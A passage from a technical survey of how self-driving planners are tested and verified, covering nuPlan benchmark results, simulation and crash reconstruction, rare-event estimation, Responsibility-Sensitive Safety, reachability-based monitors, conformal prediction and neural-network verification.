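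The closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100 and rewards progress, distance in time from a collision, comfort and keeping to the speed limit. A collision that is the car's fault usually reduces the score for that scene to zero. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners on 1,118 scenes:

| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, replayed traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
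|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open has the best open-loop score of any planner in the table, although its only inputs are the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other road users. In closed loop, its errors add up, and in one example it leaves the road. IDM follows the centre of a lane that the human driver may not have chosen, so it scores badly against the recording, but it stays on the road.

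PDM-Closed, which Dauner and colleagues designed, is only slightly more elaborate. It generates 15 paths from five target speeds and three sideways positions and simulates each for 4 seconds, assuming that everybody else keeps a constant speed and direction. It then picks the path with the highest score, and it brakes hard if even that path leads to a collision within 2 seconds. Its scoring function closely resembles nuPlan's, so part of its lead may come from optimizing for the score used to evaluate it.

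Rule-based planners might also benefit because the reacting traffic follows IDM too. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents nuPlan's own results, acknowledges that this may give them an unfair advantage. But this advantage can't explain the whole result, because IDM also beat every learned planner in tests with replayed traffic.

### Learned planners in 2026

Learned planners have nearly closed the gap since then. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the same 1,118 scenes. FlowDrive, a learned planner, scores 91.2 with replayed traffic, just behind PDM-Closed at 92.8. With reacting traffic it drops to 85.4, while PDM-Closed scores 92.1. GIGAFLOW, a closed-source learned planner, is an exception and outscores PDM-Closed with reacting traffic, at 93.8. It was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a planner drives in simulation and is rewarded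 for driving well, so its training included recovering from its own mistakes. *GRID-Planner* (Yang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) likewise trains a planner on its own simulated driving and reports 35.8 percent fewer collisions than without this training.

*ExecDiffuser* (2026) reports an average score of 85.62 over six nuPlan settings, against 84.49 for PDM-Closed. This is weak evidence that planners trained by imitation now outperform rule-based ones. Look (2026) points out in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* that two of the six settings use scenes other researchers selected because PDM-Closed does poorly on them. On the ordinary scenes with reacting traffic, *ExecDiffuser* scores about 87, which is 5 points below PDM-Closed.

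Combinations of rules and learning do better than either alone. Mosaic takes one path from a version of FlowDrive with added rules and one from PDM-Closed. It rejects any path that it predicts will cause a collision within 2 seconds, then picks the better of those that remain. It scores 95.6 with replayed traffic and 94.2 with reacting traffic. Mosaic caused 16 collisions, compared with 25 for each planner alone. On interPlan, a benchmark of unusual scenes with a lot of interaction, its score drops to 54.1, which is 10 points above the better of its two planners.

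### Replaying and altering recorded scenes

Replayed traffic can't react to the car being tested, so if that car brakes earlier than the human driver did, the car behind drives into it. Dauner and colleagues describe replayed traffic as excessively aggressive, and traffic controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which keeps to the lane centre, as unrealistically passive.

Developers therefore train traffic agents, learned models that control the other road users. A traffic agent is much like a motion predictor run in a loop. It predicts several possible movements for a cyclist, picks one at random according to their probabilities, moves the cyclist a fraction of a second forward and predicts again. Each run of the same scene produces different traffic, and the cyclist can respond to our car.

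Errors also compound in traffic agents that imitate people, so a simulation may become less realistic the longer it runs. According to *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025), most learned traffic simulators work only over short periods, such as 8 seconds, or in particular regions.

Researchers can also add road users that were not in the original recording. HUGSIM, a simulator for end-to-end driving systems, rebuilds recorded streets in 3D so it can produce camera images from positions the recording car never occupied. It then inserts cars that stand still, approach, cross or steer at the car being tested.

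Look used HUGSIM to find out why UniAD, one of the end-to-end systems from the previous section, crashes so often. He kept its perception and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. Nine scored higher than UniAD's planner and seven scored lower. The best raised the score from 32.0 to 41.8 out of 100. UniAD's planner hit a stationary car in 31 of 80 scenes, and the best textbook planner did so in 13. There was no gain against cars that steered at the simulated car, because UniAD's predictions didn't anticipate the turn.

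UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 of the 436 scenes. In 31 of those, the textbook planner completed the route with the same perception, so a better plan was available. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look's results don't show whether perception or planning caused the collisions. Repeating those runs with the true positions of the cars would help to separate the two.

### Reconstructing fatal crashes

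A developer can rebuild real dangerous scenes instead of inventing them. In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) at Waymo reconstructed 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put Waymo's system in the place of one of the drivers. When the system replaced the driver who had started the conflict, for example by running a red light, it avoided every crash, which is unsurprising because it stops at red lights. When it replaced the other driver, who had to respond, it avoided 82 percent of the crashes and made another 10 percent less severe.

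These percentages need a comparison, because an alert human might have avoided many of the same crashes. Waymo's researchers built a model of such a driver, which they call NIEON, for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". When another road user does something a driver wouldn't expect, the model driver starts to respond after a delay based on human data. In a second study of reconstructed fatal crashes, Scanlon and colleagues (2022) found that the model driver avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes and Waymo's system 75 percent. The model driver reduced the risk of serious injury by 84 percent and Waymo's system by 93 percent. The sample was small, so the difference in avoided crashes amounts to only a few crashes.

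In the pedestrian example, the delay assumed for the model driver can decide whether a system looks better or worse than that driver. If the model driver takes 1.5 seconds to begin braking, a car travelling at 10 metres per second covers 15 of the 20 metres first. Braking at 6 metres per second squared over the last 5 metres leaves a speed of √(100 − 2 × 6 × 5), or 6.3 metres per second, so the car hits the pedestrian at about 23 km/h. With a delay of 1.1 seconds, the same driver stops in time. A system that responds after 1.3 seconds would therefore look better than the first model driver and worse than the second. Waymo has since applied its model to a real collision, in which one of its cars struck a child in Santa Monica.

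Reconstructed crashes also favour the automated system in one respect, because they are all crashes that humans had. They exclude crashes that only an automated car would cause, for instance by stopping in a live lane when its software fails to interpret the scene. Waymo's own researchers designed the comparison, built the model driver and ran the simulations.

### Searching for failures

A search program can look for crashes that nobody has recorded. It varies conditions in the simulation, such as when a pedestrian steps out or how noisy the sensors are, to try to make the car crash. Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), about a survey by Stanford and NASA researchers, distinguishes three aims: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure.

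Finding just any failure is of limited use in city traffic. Anthony Corso, who co-wrote the survey, notes that some freak situation will always cause a crash. If a pedestrian sprints into the road a metre ahead of the car, for example, engineers learn nothing about the planner from the crash. Yet seven of the nine available tools in the survey did no more than find some failure.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure. Researchers first developed it for systems that prevent aircraft from colliding, and later applied it to cars. It uses reinforcement learning to train a search program, which receives a reward for causing a crash and a penalty for every improbable event it uses. Suppose one crash requires a pedestrian to sprint, which happens once in 1,000 crossings, and the detector to miss her in two separate frames, each with a probability of 1 in 100. If these events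 are independent, the crash has a probability of 1 in 10 million. Another crash requires only three misses, with a probability of 1 in a million, so it earns a higher score. This result directs engineers to the detector rather than to the sprinting pedestrian. But the method doesn't measure how often the car crashes overall, because it looks for one likely route to a crash and doesn't add up all of them.

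### Counting rare crashes

Suppose the true probability p of a crash is 1 in a million per simulated run. The obvious way to estimate p is to do N runs and divide the number of crashes by N. The typical relative error of this estimate is about 1/√(Np), where Np is the expected number of crashes. A relative error of 10 percent therefore requires about 100 crashes, which takes about 100 million runs.

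Importance sampling reduces the number of runs needed by making crashes more frequent and then correcting the estimate. Suppose engineers alter the simulated traffic so that a crash occurs once in 100 runs, 10,000 times the original rate. They then count each crash as 1/10,000 of a crash. After 10,000 runs they have about 100 crashes, which count as 0.01 of a crash, and dividing that by 10,000 runs gives a rate of 1 in a million. The relative error is again about 10 percent, with one ten-thousandth of the runs.

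The correction differs from run to run. If a dangerous cut-in has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening in normal traffic and a 1 in 5 chance in the altered traffic, a crash after that cut-in counts as 1/1,000 of a crash. If other events in the run also had altered probabilities, the engineers multiply the corrections. When the corrections vary widely, a few crashes account for most of the estimate, and its error grows.

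Tests with altered traffic can also miss a whole type of crash. Suppose half the true risk comes from cut-ins and half from pedestrians, but the engineers only make cut-ins more frequent. In 10,000 runs, the chance of seeing a pedestrian crash is about 10,000 × 0.0000005, or 0.5 percent. The estimate will almost always be about half the true value, but its calculated error will still be about 10 percent, so the engineers couldn't tell from the results that it was wrong.

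Finding the right alterations by hand is difficult, since a crash may need several unusual moves in a row. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023) trains an agent to decide which vehicle should do something dangerous and when. Crashes are so rare that most steps of a simulated drive teach the agent nothing, so the researchers delete the harmless steps from the training data and connect the critical ones. They say this method estimates crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster.

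### TeraSim and the Autoware planner

TeraSim, an open-source traffic simulator, applies this method. It starts with traffic based on recorded driving and adds what Sun and colleagues call adversities, each with a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a vehicle that comes within 20 metres of one at least 5 metres per second slower may fail to brake. The researchers set the probabilities so that accidents are about as frequent in the simulation as in real traffic. The trained agent then makes dangerous events more frequent during the test.

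One study tested the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system widely used by researchers. The planner received the true positions of surrounding objects and the true state of the traffic lights. About 6,000 test episodes took 936 hours on rented computers. The estimated crash rate was 4.16 per 1,000 miles, more than 2,000 times the study's figure for an average human driver, 1.86 per million miles.

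This result would be alarming for the Autoware planner even if the true ratio were ten times smaller, but the exact ratio is less reliable. Sun and colleagues report no margin of error, and they divide all crashes, however minor, by miles driven, while human crash statistics often leave out minor contacts. The simulated car's perfect perception probably makes its crash rate too low, since a real car would also miss objects. The result also doesn't transfer to commercial fleets, which use different planners.

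The crash rate also includes crashes that are mostly someone else's fault. In a separate demonstration with the full Autoware system, a vehicle cut in and Autoware braked to a stop, then moved off so hesitantly that the vehicle behind ran into it. The driver behind caused that crash, but engineers can still use the log to fix Autoware's hesitation. If the test had ended once Autoware avoided the first vehicle, it would have counted as a success.

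### Generated worlds and written scenarios

A world model is a network that generates the next moments of a scene, usually as video, in response to the car's actions. It replaces both the traffic simulator and the software that produces camera images. Wayve, a British developer, presented a world model called GAIA-1 in 2023. In February 2026, Waymo announced one based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3 that generates both camera and lidar data. These models can produce scenes that no fleet has recorded, such as a tornado over a motorway.

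Sun and colleagues found that the world models of 2023 and 2024 looked realistic but often moved vehicles in physically impossible ways, and did so more often the longer they ran. Newer models may do better, but even a rare error matters in a safety test. For example, if a generated car disappears behind a lorry and never comes out, a planner that would have hit it passes the test.

Language models can write test scenarios for conventional simulators. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (Hodge, Paterson and Alexander, 2026) describes a system that runs on a laptop and does this for robots and other autonomous machines. One language model receives the safety requirements and a description of the machine and its surroundings, and it writes a scenario as structured text. A second model criticises the scenario, and the first revises it. The simulator then runs the scenario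 and measures how close the machine came to failing. If the machine fails or comes close, the system writes similar scenarios. Otherwise, it writes a different one.

Hodge and colleagues report that using language models to write test scenarios finds more hazards than baseline methods. The models' training text covers so many situations that they can suggest a wheelchair on a ramp or a fallen ladder without anyone listing these in advance. But the scenarios don't have reliable probabilities. A hundred failures could come from situations that occur daily or once in a century, so engineers can use the failures to fix faults but not to estimate a crash rate.

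### Is the simulator right?

The main objection to all these methods is that a planner may perform better in the simulator than on the road. On nuPlan, the path a human drove scores only 80 out of 100 when the simulated traffic reacts to the car, because the driver chose that path among real vehicles, which moved differently.

Simulators can also rank the same planners differently. On HUGSIM, the textbook planner that came first of sixteen scores 41.8, while a version of a simpler planner that follows the centre of the route scores 34.9. On nuPlan with replayed traffic, the simpler planner scores 90.0 and the HUGSIM winner scores 81.6. Look gives one likely reason. Planners that search for their own path cut corners through the oncoming lane, which nuPlan penalises and HUGSIM ignores. The scoring rule can therefore change which planner looks safer. UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across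 versions of HUGSIM, a difference almost as large as the gain from the best textbook planner.

In *Navigating the Edge with the State-of-the-Art Insights into Corner Case Identification*, Shimanuki, Nascimento and colleagues (2025) review 110 studies that find or generate rare dangerous scenes. They list the realism of simulation among the open research gaps, and note that leading companies keep much of their method secret, so outsiders can't check how good the companies' simulators are.

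Developers can check a traffic simulator by comparing its speeds, gaps and near misses with recordings they didn't use to build it. In its Sim Agents challenge, Waymo compares many simulated continuations of a recorded scene with what really happened. Matching ordinary traffic doesn't prove that the agents behave realistically just before a crash, where recordings are scarce. TeraSim's match with real accident rates is also weaker evidence than it appears, because the researchers tuned the simulator to achieve it. A better test would be to tune it on data from one city and compare its results with data from another.

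To check simulated sensors, developers can recreate a recorded scene in simulation, feed the real and simulated images to the same perception network and compare the detections. If the network detects a half-hidden pedestrian 0.3 seconds earlier in the simulated images, a simulated car travelling at 36 km/h has 3 extra metres to brake. Developers can also stage the same manoeuvre on a test track and in simulation. The TeraSim team can do this at Mcity, a University of Michigan test site that has a virtual copy. Track tests can check braking and steering well, but developers won't stage a crash with a real pedestrian.

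The most direct way to check a simulation is to use it to predict a fleet's crash rate before the fleet starts driving, then compare the prediction with the actual rate. For minor crashes this may take months, but fatal crashes are so rare that the comparison would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

How accurate a simulator must be depends on its use. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which even a crude simulator exposed bugs in a robot's navigation. Engineers can check each such failure by reading the log or repeating the scene on a track, but they can't check a simulated crash rate this way. If all of a planner's crashes follow cut-ins, and real drivers cut in twice as often as simulated ones, the estimate will be half the true rate however many runs they do.

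## Mathematical guarantees and runtime monitors

An estimated crash rate depends on how often other drivers do dangerous things. A proof can avoid this dependence. If engineers prove that a car always stops in time when the car ahead brakes, they don't need to know how often drivers brake. But the proof holds only under its assumptions, such as how hard the car ahead can brake, so engineers need to check those as carefully as the mathematics.

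### A safe following distance

The best-known set of provable driving rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, set it out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They try to prove that a car that follows these rules will never cause a crash. They don't try to prove that it will never be in one, because a car boxed in on a motorway can't escape another car that swerves into it.

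RSS has five rules, based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. The car must not hit anyone from behind or cut in recklessly. It must not insist on its right of way, it must take care where visibility is limited, and it must avoid any crash it can avoid without causing another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues turn these rules into formulas.

The formula for the first rule gives the smallest safe gap between two cars travelling in the same direction. In the worst case, the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car takes a moment to respond, speeds up during that moment, and then brakes only moderately. Let v_r and v_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the response time, a the rear car's acceleration during that time, b its braking afterwards, and B the front car's braking. Before it stops, the rear car covers:

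- v_r ρ, the distance at its original speed during the response time
- ½aρ², the extra distance from speeding up
- (v_r + aρ)²/2b, the braking distance from its new speed

The front car covers v_f²/2B before it stops, and the rear car can use that distance too. The safe gap is therefore

d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b − v_f²/2B

or zero if the result is negative.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when the front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car accelerates at 3 metres per second squared for the 0.5 seconds it takes to respond, then brakes at 4. The gap is 7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1, or about 27.8 metres, which the rear car covers in just under 2 seconds at its initial speed.

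The proof that this gap is enough works by induction. The rear car starts at a safe distance. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the car must respond as the formula assumes, and the formula guarantees that it can stop without a collision. It must keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped, and if it has stopped, it may not set off until the gap is safe. The same argument applies each time the gap shrinks to the minimum.

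Under RSS, the car calculates a separate acceleration limit for each road user around it and obeys the strictest. This is quick to compute, but it works only because the rules never conflict. If RSS also required a car to speed up when somebody approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with the duty to brake for the car in front.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a machine-checked version of the proof for motion along the road. The researchers used KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine separate decisions with continuous motion. They also translated their model into code and derived monitors from it to check whether simulated cars behave as the model assumes.

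### The numbers behind the proof

If the front car can brake at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the safe gap grows from 27.8 to 30.7 metres. A car that kept only 27.8 metres could then hit the one in front at about 17 km/h, but only if all the other worst-case assumptions also came true. If the rear car held its speed during the response time and then braked at 6 metres per second squared, a gap of 15 metres would be enough.

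Engineers could cautiously assume that the front car can stop instantly, but the gap would then have to be 41.9 metres, and in city traffic other drivers would keep moving into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and want regulators to set the assumed values. The assumptions about the car's own abilities can also be wrong, since on ice it may not be able to brake at 4 metres per second squared.

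If another driver cuts in 10 metres ahead, the gap is immediately unsafe. Under RSS, that driver is responsible and our car must brake, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will stop in time. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends RSS to systems that assist human drivers, gives its guarantee only for traffic where everyone follows RSS.

The engineering association IEEE published a standard for such assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. It defines a minimum set, covering what other road users can reasonably be expected to do in common driving scenarios. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), these assumptions concern the motion of vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users. Developers choose the values for them, and a later guide, IEEE 3321, covers how to choose and check those values. Two developers could therefore follow IEEE 2846 and still assume different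 braking for the same lorry.

IEEE's working group on behavioural safety excludes perception and prediction errors from its standard's scope and notes that the standard doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. A car that measures a 25-metre gap as 30 metres can appear to meet the RSS requirement while following too closely.

### Everywhere another road user could be

Reachability analysis computes every position that a road user could reach within a given time. If a pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second in any direction, she will be within 2 metres of her starting point after 1 second and within 6 metres after 3 seconds. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) states that, for the car to be safe, the space it may occupy must never overlap with the space that others may occupy at the same time. As with RSS,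 the guarantee covers only behaviour that the model includes.

Applied directly, this condition makes a car far too cautious. The 6-metre circle around a pedestrian waiting at the kerb covers the whole lane, so a car that had to keep out of it for its entire plan could never pass her. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, solve much of this problem by requiring a guarantee only for the first part of the plan and for an emergency manoeuvre that follows it:

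1. The ordinary planner proposes a path, based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The checking software computes everywhere that they could legally go.
3. It finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still brake or swerve to safety.
4. It plans an emergency manoeuvre from that moment to a safe state, such as a stop in a suitable place.

If steps 3 and 4 succeed, the car may follow the proposed path up to that last moment. Before then, the software has to approve a new path with a new emergency manoeuvre. If it can't, the car carries out the manoeuvre it already has. A car that starts from a standstill therefore always has a safe way to stop, by the same kind of induction as in RSS.

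The calculation has to finish while the car is moving. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) notes that reachability analyses need so much computing that engineers traditionally ran them at the design stage. The Munich researchers behind this method use simplified models of cars and pedestrians, which can move more freely than real ones. According to *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, a page from the Technical University of Munich, the positions these models can reach include all those that real road users could reach. The simplification therefore adds caution but doesn't leave out dangers. Pek and Althoff report computing times under 40 milliseconds.

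*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. The guarantee doesn't cover a driver who runs a red light. In simulations based on critical scenes recorded in city traffic, the car followed only safe paths, even when its planner ignored other traffic.

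Pek and Althoff also tested the method in a BMW over 127 drives. In some, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and swerved from side to side towards a foam car. The emergency manoeuvres prevented a collision in every drive. Because the track scenes were simple, they also applied the method to recordings of a human driver on a 17-kilometre route near Munich, treating the driver's steering and braking as the proposed path.

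In the recording with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 checks failed, so the car would have begun an emergency manoeuvre. Pek and Althoff examined each case and found that 47 interventions were justified, most often because the driver was following too closely. The other 54 were needless, 33 of them because the software lacked the right-of-way rules. Needless interventions would have taken about 12 seconds of a 23-minute drive. The longest would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30 percent. Pek and Althoff expect that passengers wouldn't immediately notice, but a driver close behind might.

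This drawback is modest, but it was measured on only one route, where the legal limits were clear because the human driver had the right of way on most of the roads. The measurement also leaves out a large source of caution, because Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view and don't test for people who are still hidden.

To protect hidden people, the software could assume that somebody is always about to step out. Suppose our car leaves a 2-metre gap when it passes the parked van, and brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a 0.3-second delay. Pedestrians move at up to 2 metres per second, the limit in Pek and Althoff's tests, so one who steps out needs at least 1 second to reach the car's path. At 8.4 metres per second (30 km/h), the car needs 0.3 × 8.4 + 8.4²/12 = 8.4 metres to stop, which is also how far it travels in 1 second at that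 speed. The car can therefore stop in time if the pedestrian appears more than 8.4 metres ahead, and if the pedestrian appears closer, the front of the car passes before the pedestrian reaches its path.

But a child can run at 4 metres per second and would need only half a second, which lowers the highest safe speed to 2.4 metres per second, or about 9 km/h. Few people would use a taxi that slowed to 9 km/h beside every parked van, so somebody has to decide which pedestrians the guarantee will not cover.

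### A learned planner and a simple monitor

The Munich software can check paths from any planner, so it fits a more general design in which a complex learned planner proposes a path and a runtime monitor accepts or rejects it. Mobileye's researchers originally intended RSS as such a monitor too. In *SanDRA* (2025), a language model proposes driving actions and a reachability analysis checks them.

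The main advantage is that only the monitor needs a proof. Engineers can retrain the planner on new data every week without redoing the proof. They can also make the planner as complicated as they like, because a bad path should lead to an emergency manoeuvre rather than a crash.

The monitor can be simple only if something else does the difficult work of perception. To check a path past the van, the monitor needs the position, speed and type of every nearby road user, the edges of the lane, the grip of the road and the areas the sensors can't see. If it gets all this from the same neural networks as the planner, it inherits their mistakes. When the detector misses the pedestrian, the planner proposes driving on and the monitor finds nothing in the way.

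The two can also fail together for other reasons. Both may use an outdated map that still shows a lane as open after roadworks have closed it. Both may calculate braking distances for a dry road when the road is wet. Both may also stop working if a computer they share loses power, so developers duplicate hardware as well.

A monitor with its own sensors and detection software reduces the problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They aim for a fatality rate of one per billion hours of driving and argue that this redundancy would cut the necessary test data to roughly 100,000 hours.

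The argument depends heavily on the subsystems failing independently. Suppose that each of two subsystems fails dangerously in one hour out of 30,000. If the failures are independent, both occur in the same hour about once in 900 million hours. But if 1 percent of one subsystem's failures come from something that also disables the other, such as fog, both fail about once in 3 million hours, which is 300 times as often. Engineers would need a great deal of data to tell whether the share of failures with a common cause is 1 percent or zero.

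A second detector also adds false alarms. If either detector can make the car brake, the car brakes whenever one of them reports a pedestrian who isn't there. Requiring both to agree reduces these false alarms, but the car can then hit a pedestrian because one detector missed them.

After the monitor rejects a path, the car still needs time and space for its fallback manoeuvre. In *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues (2026) propose that developers measure this directly for each kind of fault and each part of the operational design domain. Developers would record how long the car takes to detect the fault, begin the manoeuvre and reach a stable stop, as well as where it stops and how often it succeeds, with a margin of error.

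Shinde and colleagues then compare the fallback a car is designed to use with the one available on the road. A car may be designed to pull onto the shoulder, for example, but if the shoulder is blocked, it may have to stop in its lane, which is a much worse fallback. Under their proposal, developers would have to either collect more evidence or exclude such roads from the operational design domain. The proposal is a framework for gathering evidence, and the thresholds for passing still need to be set for each type of vehicle.

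### Safety margins from past errors

RSS and reachability analysis rely on limits on what other road users can do. Conformal prediction instead sets a safety margin from a predictor's past errors. The method works with any predictor, including a neural network that nobody can interpret. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) combined it with a planner and tested the combination in numerical experiments with a mobile robot and a self-driving car.

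Suppose engineers want a circle that contains a pedestrian's true position 2 seconds from now with a probability of 95 percent:

1. They run the predictor on 99 recorded scenes that they didn't use for training. For each scene, they measure the distance between the predicted and the true position.
2. They sort these 99 errors from smallest to largest.
3. They take the 95th smallest. Let this be 1.2 metres.
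4. In each new scene, they draw a circle of radius 1.2 metres around the predicted position, and the planner keeps the car out of it.

This works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when all 100 errors are ordered by size. The chance that it is among the 95 smallest, and so is no larger than 1.2 metres, is 95 in 100. In general, with N calibration scenes and an allowed failure rate α, engineers take the error with rank (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

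A planner needs a circle for every time step of its plan. By the union bound, the chance of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the chances at each step. For a plan with 20 steps, engineers can therefore divide the allowed 5 percent by 20, which leaves 0.25 percent for each step. The rank is then 0.9975 × (N + 1), and it can't be higher than N because there are only N errors, so N must be at least 399. With exactly 399 scenes, the rule picks the largest error at every step, which may give very wide circles. *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* names the union bound as a possible source of excess caution.

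Engineers can avoid the union bound by giving each scene a single score. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) divide the error at each step by the typical error for that step, since later predictions are usually worse. The largest result is the scene's score. This makes 99 scenes enough, and the 95th smallest score sets the size of every circle.

The 95 percent is an average over random choices of calibration data as well as new scenes, as *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) points out. Some of those scenes are easy and some are hard, and the hard ones probably matter most for safety. If nine scenes in ten are easy and the circle contains the pedestrian in 99 percent of them, it could contain her in only 59 percent of the hard ones and still reach 95 percent overall.

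A pedestrian who leaves the circle doesn't necessarily get hit, since she may walk away from the car. Still, a failure rate of 5 percent per scene is very high for a car that meets many pedestrians in an hour. To bring it down to one in a million, engineers would need at least 999,999 calibration scenes. Conformal prediction therefore still needs huge amounts of data when failures must be rare.

### When other drivers react or the city changes

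The argument about ranks fails if the new scene comes from a different source than the calibration scenes. The planner can cause this. Suppose engineers recorded pedestrians in front of a slow, cautious car and got a small circle. The planner uses the small circle to drive faster and closer, and pedestrians hesitate or jump back, so their behaviour no longer matches the recordings. If engineers record new scenes and get a larger circle, the car becomes more cautious and the pedestrians' behaviour changes again.

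Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, break this cycle by changing the plan in small steps. They first plan with a circle they know is large enough, drive that plan repeatedly and calibrate a new radius from the results. Before using the new radius, they add an allowance for how much pedestrians might react to the change in plan. For example, if changing the car's acceleration by 1 metre per second squared can shift a pedestrian's path by at most 0.3 metres, and the next plan changes the acceleration by 0.5, the allowance is 0.15 metres.

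The guarantee then holds in every round, but it relies on knowing that figure of 0.3 metres. It also assumes that a small change in the car's driving causes only a small change in what others do. But if a car approaches slightly more slowly, a pedestrian who would have waited may decide to cross, which puts her several metres from where she would have been. For 95 percent coverage with 95 percent confidence, the formula also requires at least 600 runs of each plan.

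*Who Moved My Distribution?* (Binny, 2025) also uses repeated recalibration and gives conditions under which the process converges. In simulations with two and three road users, its success rate was up to 9.6 percent higher than that of other conformal methods.

A new city causes a similar problem through distribution shift. Suppose 95 percent of the errors in the first city were below 1.2 metres and 80 percent were below 0.8 metres. If every error in the second city is one and a half times as large, the 1.2-metre circle contains the pedestrian in only 80 percent of scenes, but the software would still report 95 percent.

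Rahaman and colleagues address changes that the car can observe, such as heavier traffic or poorer visibility. They train a generative model to produce errors typical of each traffic density. While driving, the car measures the density, generates matching calibration data and calculates new circles. Because the generated data aren't perfect, the method widens the circles according to how far the data might be from reality. In a simulator, this method led to fewer safety violations than an earlier one that used fixed calibration data.

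This repair is promising for changes that engineers can name and measure in advance. It would not help much if drivers in the new city were more willing to ignore a red light and the model had no input for that. Engineers must also choose the extra width before they know how different the new city is. If the width is too small, the guarantee fails, and if it is very large, the car may hardly move. Recording local traffic before the service opens would help them choose.

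### Proving something about the network itself

Formal verification tries to prove that a network's output has some property for every input within a range. For example, it might try to prove that a pedestrian detector still reports a pedestrian if the brightness of each pixel in a given image changes by up to 1 percent. Testing can't settle this, because there are far too many combinations of pixel changes to try.

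Many networks consist of units that pass on their input if it is positive and otherwise output zero. If a verifier assumes which of the two each unit does, the network becomes a linear formula that the verifier can check exactly. But each unit that could do either doubles the number of cases to check. Twenty such units give about a million cases, and 300 give more than 10⁹⁰.

Verifiers avoid most of these cases by calculating the range of possible outputs for each layer in turn. This is fast but can overstate the range. Suppose two units receive the same number, somewhere between −1 and 1, and the network subtracts one unit's output from the other's. The result is always 0, but a simple range calculation lets each output vary separately from 0 to 1, so it gives a range of −1 to 1. A network may therefore be safe even if a verifier fails to prove it.

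Whether a verifier can handle a network therefore depends on how much the input is allowed to change, as well as on the number of units. A large network may be manageable if the brightness changes by up to 0.1 percent, because most units then have only one possible behaviour. If it changes by up to 5 percent, even a much smaller network may be too hard to verify.

Reviews from a few years ago found little of this work for cars. *Safety of autonomous vehicles* (2023) describes the verification of deep networks as little studied. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) mentions research on networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, but calls the performance of such networks in road vehicles an open question. Verification tools have probably improved since, so neither review is a reliable guide to how large a network the tools can handle now.

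Even with much faster tools, engineers would still have to specify what to prove. If a small network decides how hard to brake from the gap between two cars and their speeds, engineers can write down the RSS requirement and try to prove it for every combination of those three numbers. A pedestrian detector has no such complete specification. Engineers can prove that it tolerates small changes to an image they already have, but a different coat or posture changes the image far more than the proof covers.

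A proof also applies only to the exact numbers in the network. If engineers later round those numbers to make the network run faster on the car's computer, they have to repeat the verification on the rounded version.

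## Deep learning on the car's own computer

Rounding is one of the changes a network goes through between training and use in a car. Developers train the network in a data centre, where electricity and memory are plentiful. The car's computer has to run perception, prediction and planning together, many times a second, without overheating or draining the battery. Developers therefore shrink the network and convert it to run on the car's chips. They then have to show that the differences don't affect the driving before they can apply the original network's test results to the converted one.

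### What happens to the network

Pruning removes the individual numbers or whole units that contribute least to a network's output. Distillation trains a small network to copy the outputs of a larger one, often to restore accuracy lost in pruning. Quantization stores the network's numbers with fewer bits. A compiler then translates the result into instructions for an accelerator, a chip that does many multiplications at once. The compiler merges layers and changes the order of additions. Developers have to replace any operation the chip doesn't support. In the car, the network also has to share memory and processor time with other software.

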